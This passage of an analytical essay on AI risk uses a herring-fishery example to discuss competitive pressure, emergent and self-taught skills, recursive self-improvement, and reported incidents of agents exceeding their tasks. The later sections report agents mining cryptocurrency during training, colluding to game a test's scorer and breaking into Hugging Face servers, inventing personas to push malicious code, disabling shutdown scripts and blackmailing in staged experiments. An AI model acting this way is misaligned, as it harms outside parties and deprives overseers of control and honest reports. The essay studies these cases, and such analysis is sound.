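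This excuse stops holding, however, after a few seasons of shrinking catches, when the owners can see what their five requests do to the herring. An owner who renews the order knows what will probably follow, even if he can't prevent it alone. Those who insist on human responsibility could fairly say that he has chosen to take part in the overfishing.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have more recently fought for rules on the use of AI. Countries also regulate technology differently, so Jedlička expects several different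 futures instead of the same decline everywhere.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but resistance may not stop it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. If dismissed crews blockaded the automated fleet, workers at the cannery that buys its cheap fish might oppose them. Even if the crews won and got their boats back, they might fish just as hard.

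Regulators have a better chance, at least on paper. The ministry could ignore the submissions and set a lower catch. It would then have to stop companies from exceeding it, which a fine can do if

*p* × *F* > £600,000

where *p* is the probability of catching an offender and *F* is the fine. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine has to be more than £1.2 million.

The harder part is getting a government to impose such a fine and keep it. Critch imagined countries relaxing their rules to attract automated firms, and a fishing fleet could similarly register wherever enforcement was weakest. Kulveit and colleagues expected most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading the limits that cost them more profit. They accepted that stopgaps could still provide time, and called for international coordination.

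Well-behaved AI systems might help with that. In the example, an agreement not to ask for more would save each company £1 million, so the owners have good reason to want one. Their AI systems could draft it overnight, compare landing records and detect cheating sooner than human inspectors would. Kulveit and colleagues suggested AI delegates to speak for people's interests, and better bargaining tools. Critch also thought some agent-agnostic processes could be good, and he supported competition among firms to find better ways of regulating AI.

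But an obedient AI will also break the agreement if its owner tells it to, and the owner still gains £600,000 from this unless there is a penalty. A sixth company could refuse to sign and profit from everyone else's restraint. Competition authorities might treat a pact to land less fish as a cartel. AI can make an agreement easier to reach and monitor, but somebody still has to punish those who break it.

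### What AI adds

Five companies with human managers could make the same five requests, so none of this requires AI. That is consistent with Chiang's view, since his complaint was about companies. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, because it could take over nearly all the thinking, including the decisions. It might also follow existing incentives more closely than people do. For example, an AI would not miss the deadline for a quota request, as a tired manager might, so it would not leave herring in the sea for that reason.

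For a fishery, this may be only a difference of degree, and nobody knows how large it is. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but so far their case rests on reasoning and historical comparison rather than such measurements. Competition may also help explain why a company skips precautions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents broke out of a test to finish their task.

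Unlike the other views, this one predicts harm even when every system obeys. In the example, the training worked and nobody wanted the herring gone, so neither better training nor policing people who want to empty the sea would solve the problem. Tool AI wouldn't help either, because five advisers would make the same recommendation and five owners would follow it. If one careful company held back alone, it would not solve the problem. It would lose £1.6 million instead of £1 million, and might eventually have to sell its boats to the others.

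Critch thought it worth working on both the AI systems and the pressure on them, but if competition is the cause, changing the rules should help even if the software stays the same. Suppose one owner bought all five companies and asked for the highest profit over the next thirty years. He would bear the whole £2 million loss for every extra £1 million earned, so the same obedient software would advise him against the extra catch. Experiments with AI agents sharing a simulated stock can test part of this. If the herring still collapsed under a single owner, competition between companies could not be the reason, and investigators would have to examine the AI's goals.

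## Whether AI systems learn skills nobody asked them to learn

Senator Murphy made the proverb's first claim about a real product when he tweeted that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" chemistry. Melanie Mitchell answered in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that the training data already included plenty of chemistry.

Each of them was partly right. OpenAI didn't need to set chemistry as a goal for ChatGPT to pick some up, but ChatGPT didn't choose to learn it either. It learned some chemistry because the subject was in its training text. According to VICE's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*, chemists who saw the tweet called ChatGPT's chemistry superficial and often wrong.

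Whether a system has learned something by itself depends on who started the learning, who defined success, and whether the system retains what it learned after the session ends. The answers vary with how the system learned the skill.

### Reading everything first

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. During training, according to The Yale Review, the model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing word. A separate program, the optimiser, then changes the weights to make the right word more probable.

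Suppose a model is being trained to predict the next word, and the passage is "Hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide react to form water and common". A model that has learned no chemistry will guess badly, and the optimiser will adjust its weights to make "salt" more likely. After enough passages like this, the weights contain a good deal of chemistry and, by the same process, of information about where herring spawn. The developers start the training and choose the text, and the model does not identify gaps in its knowledge or seek more text to fill them. What it learns stays in the weights for every later user.

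Language models learn in the opposite order from the one in the proverb. If a company adapts one to run its trawlers, the model will already have been trained on oceanography texts before it learns to fish.

A user can also teach a model something for the length of a conversation, which is called *in-context learning*. If a skipper pastes in thirty lines of his private logbook code with translations, the model may well be able to read a new line. The skipper starts the lesson and judges the result. The model's weights don't change, so he has to paste the lines in again in the next conversation. VICE identified in-context learning as the source of the confusion about ChatGPT teaching itself.

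### Skills that appear as models grow

Developers don't always know in advance what a trained model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Its examples include arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, both of which Harris and Raskin used in their talk. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion weights.

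Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
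|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but the right-hand column alone shows almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its improvement looked much less sudden.

This is a good objection to the idea that abilities appear suddenly, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. A skipper who receives a position with one wrong digit may end up in another country's waters, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to him. A skill can also improve smoothly without anybody having asked for it. The developers built a larger model, trained it to predict text as before, and found out afterwards that it could answer questions in Persian.

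### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers now follow this first stage with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. Training on one kind of task sometimes improves a model at another, which researchers call *transfer*. If transfer were strong and general, a model trained only on algebra might also get better at fishing.

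Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this on two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each 48,000 mathematics problems and trained it for 200 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per round, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. Then they tested both models on other subjects. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
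|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models got better at mathematics, but the same problems also made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. In one test, a user wanted five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the single correct request to a database. After training, it made the same request but failed because it had picked up a habit nobody had asked for, generating made-up further exchanges and repeating the request.

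Earlier studies had found similar limits. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics carried over to other subjects better when models learned by reinforcement learning than when they imitated worked solutions, which often made them lose skills they already had. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found transfer between mathematics and code but little to subjects without that formal structure. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science improved even when the practice problems came from other subjects, but logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when the model practised them directly. Estimating a fish stock relies largely on tables and simulations, so a model would probably need direct practice to learn it well.

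The researchers in that last study thought that the subjects in which the model improved had featured heavily in its original training text, and that practice drew out knowledge it already had. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, agrees. Cheng and colleagues tried to check this by comparing single attempts with repeated ones. On the AIME 2024 competition, the untrained Qwen solved 16 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 90 per cent within 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it solved 33 per cent at the first attempt but only 83 per cent within 1,024. The training made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but left it unable to solve a few that it had solved before.

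That wasn't true of BoxNet puzzles, where training raised the share that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in 3,840 of the trained model's answers and found that 487, or 12.7 per cent, used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but one that the untrained model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in any of 16 answers.

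In all these experiments, people chose the problems, a program checked the answers against a fixed standard, and the changes stayed in the weights. The closest thing to an unrequested skill was a side effect, and people had to run tests to find out whether it was a gain or a loss. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The Yale Review, which quotes him, also describes an experiment by Apple researchers in which several models did much worse on sums about picking kiwis when the question mentioned that five of the kiwis were small.

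### Exercises the system sets for itself

Some researchers have let the system choose its own problems, which is much closer to what Murphy described. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager proposed tasks based on its surroundings and possessions. If it was beside a river and had a fishing rod, for example, it might propose catching a fish. It then wrote a program to carry out the task and checked whether the program had worked. It saved successful programs in a library and reused them in harder tasks. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents.

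Voyager's designers told it to discover as many different things as possible, but not which tools to make or when. It explored because it was instructed to. Voyager stored the skills it learned in a library that it could carry into a new Minecraft world. The weights of GPT-4, its underlying model, never changed, so without the library Voyager would have had to start again.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, went further by changing the weights. One model both wrote small programming puzzles and solved them, and ordinary software ran the code to check the answers. The difficulty was to stop the model from writing puzzles that were trivial or impossible. If the model solved a puzzle in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for having written it was

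1 − *s* if *s* is above 0, and 0 if *s* = 0

The model earned no reward for writing a puzzle that it solved in all eight attempts or in none, and 0.875 for one that it solved once in eight. It therefore did best by writing puzzles that it could solve only occasionally. One version with 7 billion weights gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although nobody had given it any practice problems.

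This is evidence that a system can set its own exercises and keep what it learns. But the researchers started the process and wrote the formula that defined success, and the model had already learned from a great deal of human text. The method also depends on a quick, reliable check. A computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second, whereas a fishing agent that sets itself the task of predicting next spring's herring must wait until spring to find out whether it was right. It could practise on a simulated sea instead, but would then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

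More recent systems modify themselves directly. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field up to 21 November, describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited those weights. Its score on mathematics problems it hadn't seen rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models either didn't improve or got worse. The survey also cites a study in which checking the changes accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement.

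### What remains after the trip

Developers generally stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers can't just leave the training running, because new adjustments overwrite old ones. A model trained on this week's herring data might lose some of its French. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and they call the ability to keep adding knowledge without such losses *continual learning*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

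By late November 2026, there was little public evidence that AI systems learn skills nobody asked them to learn. 虎嗅网 found that agents could rewrite their tools, instructions and stored experience and keep the changes for later tasks. One of them, ELITE, raised its score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent without any change to its underlying model. The survey treated direct editing of weights as experimental and found no proof that a model could train itself in general. Companies may have methods they haven't published.

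Saved notes and programs may be enough for a fishery. Suppose the cod move and an agent studies water temperature to find them, as Barnett and Gillen would expect. If it saves a program that forecasts where the fish will go, it can use what it learned next season, although nobody told it to study oceanography. This is the nearest present methods come to the proverb. But the company started the process by ordering cod and still measures success in cod. It can also open the file and read what the agent has learned, which is far harder to do with a model's weights.

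### AI that works on AI

An agent that studies the sea between trips wouldn't improve too quickly for its owner to respond. The proverb depends on a fast takeoff, in which an AI does improve that quickly. The usual argument for one comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. People now call this *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for progress that needs no humans or that keeps accelerating.

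In the weakest sense, this is already happening. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote the code for the first Claude themselves, later copied short pieces from chatbots, and now use agents that write whole files. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic put Claude's share of its newly merged code at 80 per cent in May 2026.

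Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected more of the companies' figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in one comparison, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

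These figures show that the companies rely heavily on their own systems, but they are poor measures of how much research has sped up. An engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without having eight times as many good ideas, and a hundredfold rise may start from a very low base. 虎嗅网 reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of the company's code changes go through with little human involvement.

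People also still choose the direction of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (30 November 2026) likewise states that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

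### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues point out a gap in Good's argument. A better machine may build a better one, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. So they asked how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

Suppose a discovery makes a company's methods 1 per cent more efficient, so that it needs about 1 per cent less computation to reach the same level of ability. By their estimate, this adds 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Suppose each whole point makes the company's research 15 per cent more productive. The discovery then increases research effort by

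0.065 × 15% ≈ 1%

Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. The first discovery then leads to another just as large. Each round is larger than the last if a point on the index is worth more than 15 per cent, and smaller if it is worth less.

To see where the industry stood, Cunningham and colleagues took the most generous figure available, Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since the release of its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was probably close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham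 and colleagues thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high.

At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to further gains of about 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2 per cent, and the total reaches about 2.4 per cent before the effect dies away. AI can therefore speed up AI research a great deal without causing a runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic, and adds that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

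The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' 9 per cent would exceed it. But the recent surge in computing for AI coding suggests that research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. They also expect the value of each point to rise as models improve. Two of them said in METR's note that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

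Two months after the paper, METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic. In August, the company had said it didn't believe its models were yet speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best estimate was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (1.9 times, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*), though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On these figures, the pace without that AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

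METR had unusual access, and it ruled out the simplest alternative, that Anthropic was using more computing power to train its models. But outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

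If METR is right, the case against any acceleration has become much weaker, but the case against runaway acceleration is mostly intact. METR found that AI couldn't yet make very large contributions to the key stages of training without human help. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that AI must have sped up research work by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because it doesn't supply more chips or data. That inference is reasonable, but it also means that much of the research speedup doesn't translate into better models, which makes a runaway harder to sustain.

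The easiest improvements may also run out. Volunteers have competed for years to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly tuned version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. Human experts had needed about 16 hours for each further 1 per cent improvement, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

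At METR's upper estimate of three times the old pace, a year's worth of progress would take four months. That is fast enough to strain regulators, who may need longer to agree on a test. The proverb requires a more sudden leap, from human ability to something far greater in days or months. However, METR found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the following year.

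A faster takeoff in AI research might not carry over to fishing, either. Cunningham and colleagues think that, at first, progress is more likely to speed up in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work at once, than in messier ones that depend on data from the world. An AI that improved its own code every night could have an excellent program for steering trawlers within a week, but it would still have to wait for a survey ship to learn how many young herring survived the winter.

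## Whether AI systems act beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can do unrequested harm with skills it already has. The cannery's agent, for example, could hire boats that switch off their trackers without learning any more oceanography. For years, people who worried about this had little more than thought experiments, but by the summer of 2026 several organisations had published detailed accounts of agents doing things their operators hadn't asked for and would have stopped.

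The purpose of the unrequested act matters most in these accounts. Clearer instructions or firmer limits might stop an agent from using bad means to finish its task, but they wouldn't remove a goal of its own.

Investigators have some evidence about this because current models write out text as they work through a hard problem, and developers can store this text, which they call a *chain of thought*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models rely on it for hard tasks, so it is usually relevant to what they do next. It is imperfect evidence of why a model acted, since a model can leave out a reason or give a misleading one.

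### Mining cryptocurrency during training

ROME is a model that writes, runs and corrects software. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a closed environment. *Let It Flow* (2025, revised January 2026), their paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a digital currency.

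The agent used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. No task had asked for or required either action. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular intervals in several training runs, always during episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the programs itself.

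The harm was modest. The developers lost processing time, paid higher bills and risked legal trouble. In response, they assembled tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely, and used these in later training.

This looks a lot like Omohundro's chess robot taking over other computers. The developers called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. But an instrumental act has to serve some goal, and they didn't identify one. Coins wouldn't have helped the agent fix a bug. A training episode also ends when the task does, so the agent couldn't have spent the coins later unless it had stored them where a later copy could find them.

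The agent may have run the mining program simply because models try many things during this kind of training, much as it might have listed the files in a folder. A model trained on a lot of text about cloud servers has also been trained on text about people who mine cryptocurrency on them. The firewall would have recorded the same traffic whether or not the agent was trying to make money.

Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the agent mined more often as training continued, and whether it ever gave up progress on its task to mine. The developers' description of the incident doesn't state how often the agent mined or include any of the logs. The description is good evidence that training can produce costly behaviour that nobody requested, but it provides very little evidence of what the behaviour was for.

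### The test that many agents couldn't pass

There is far more evidence about the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and is told to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

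Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw in question didn't lead to the hidden data. The agents had no way to report that a task couldn't be done. Many looked for another way to get a passing score, and in doing so they found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had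 obtained the data. They therefore spent most of their effort finding out how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

Some of them searched Hugging Face for records of earlier tests that might contain clues. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.

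The attack wound down without anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, although agents kept interfering with OpenAI's own systems after that. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

The agents had also been wrong about the scoring. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained the data. The agents could have submitted the answers they had on the first night and passed.

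### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them mainly as searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues partly corrected this account after examining the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The scoring was the main motive for about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for solutions.

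For the purpose of sorting harms, this correction changes little. An agent that steals the answer key and one that steals the marking scheme are both trying to pass the test. The difficulty of the task was clearly important too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups gives

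(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

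Barnett and Gillen had predicted something similar, because developers who reward a result also reward whatever the agent did to get past the obstacles. OpenAI's engineers did not set out to teach the agent to steal answers, but its training rewarded stolen answers as much as honest ones.

Many of the agents also noted in their reasoning that nobody had authorised them to touch Hugging Face. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. A skipper who sees the rest of the fleet inside a closed area might reason the same way. Pinker's assurance that a capable machine would understand what its owners meant was therefore correct about these agents, but understanding didn't stop them from attacking Hugging Face.

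The agents' scruples occasionally changed what they did. One agent asked the others for permission to email a real researcher and request access to some data. Another refused, saying this would be manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to join the attack, while more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at its height took part. Only three to six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none did.

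These findings rely on AI agents to search and summarise about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators caught several of its mistakes, expected that they had missed others, and didn't have time to check the motives carefully. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators said they had marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. The number of agents involved in the attack is probably about right, but the exact split between motives is much less certain.

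### Lying to a stranger

Later that month, an agent tried to deceive a member of the public during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had given seven models challenges on simulated computer networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in all.

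In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to get strangers to run files it sent them, and left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, which later agents found and used.

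The volunteer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they ended every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

AISI says the agent did all this to solve the challenge. A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the challenge harder than intended and led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with modern safety training wouldn't need to be told.

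AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agent treated these people as real. The networks were simulated, so the agent might have taken the volunteer for part of the simulation. If it did, its lies tell us less about how it would treat someone it recognised as a real person, though they would have caused the volunteer just as much trouble.

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3 per cent). The other five models never did in 44 runs between them, but a model that goes beyond the test in 5 per cent of runs would still have about a one in ten chance (0.95⁴⁴) of not doing so in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so agents independently went beyond the test fewer than 19 times.

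### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

These incidents surprised the people running the tests, but other researchers have deliberately built situations in which a model can resist shutdown. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown program and kept working. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In some later versions of the experiment, the rate for some models reached 97 per cent.

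Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nobody had told them which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then clarified its own instructions and found that resistance became rarer but persisted in some models. Confusion about priorities therefore probably caused most of the resistance. That is less worrying than a survival instinct, but it could still keep an owner from recalling a fishing fleet before it had finished an order.

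Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had a model handle email at a fictional company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Some models resorted to blackmail even when being replaced would not interfere with any goal the researchers had given them.

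Of these cases, this is the clearest sign of a model acting to preserve itself rather than to finish a job, but it is also the most contrived. The researchers put a threat and a means of blackmail in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to respond. A model trained on thousands of novels may well have been continuing a familiar plot. Anthropic said it had seen nothing like this in real use.

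In another version, Claude had to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. An obviously artificial scenario can therefore make a model look better than it is, as well as worse. METR gave little weight to such staged demonstrations when it assessed the risk from AI companies' own agents, which seems sensible because a line or two of instructions can change the result so much.

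### Means or aims

Nobody ordered the harm in any of these cases, which separates them from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where people chose the victims. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this sort of thing "genie behavior", as Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, reminds his readers. A genie grants the wish in a way that the person who made it would have refused, so the name fits harm by unrequested means. It doesn't fit every case equally well:

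| Case | What the unrequested act was for | Nearest kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Unknown, but not its task | Undecided |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Passing a test, or helping other agents to pass | Mostly unrequested means |
| AISI's test | Solving the challenge | Unrequested means |
| Palisade's experiments | Finishing the problems | Unrequested means, with nobody hurt |
| Anthropic's blackmail story | Staying in use, sometimes with no task at stake | Without a principal, but fictional |

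The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify than the table suggests, because some agents gave up their own tasks to help others. Agents on the message board needed volunteers for experiments to find out how the scoring worked, and these experiments were likely to crash the volunteer's own run. Some agreed after other agents urged them to think of the hundreds who would benefit. No agent's assignment included helping others cheat, and in these cases doing so interfered with the assignment.

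No person had given the agents this aim, so any harm they did in pursuing it comes close to harm without a principal, as defined here. OpenAI thinks this aim came from training. The company had taught its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and it believes the habit of cooperating spread to situations where the tool was switched off. If so, the training also gave the agents something like loyalty to other agents, which nobody intended and which their operators discovered only after a break-in.

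That does go further than the cannery's agent did, but only a little. The agents were helping each other pass tests that people had set. Many volunteers had also concluded that they were going to fail anyway. One that still had plenty of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Only 21 of the 100 agents in the motive study mentioned helping others as a reason to join the attack.

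The volunteers risked ending their own runs once they had nothing left to win. This also fits poorly with the popular idea that agents will cling to existence because they have a will to live. It does fit Omohundro's reasoning, in which survival is only a means to other goals.

What the agents gathered provided more support for instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 mentioned an interest in passwords or shared computing facilities that might be useful, and 44 were at least partly just looking around. Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others with more time left.

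None of this shows a lasting aim. The agent that did most to organise the group's work joined the attack partly because it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to its test, and it seems to have lost interest when it learned that they probably weren't. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return, and one told the others that the password no longer worked. No agent in these accounts carried on after its task had gone, as the imagined trawler system does when it leases new boats after its company has closed.

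METR had looked for this behaviour a few months earlier in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and for which it obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

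METR also concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It found that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The message board that OpenAI's agents built that summer came close to being a small rogue deployment. It went unnoticed for days, and then most of its members disappeared at once, apparently without having prepared for it.

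### From tests to ordinary work

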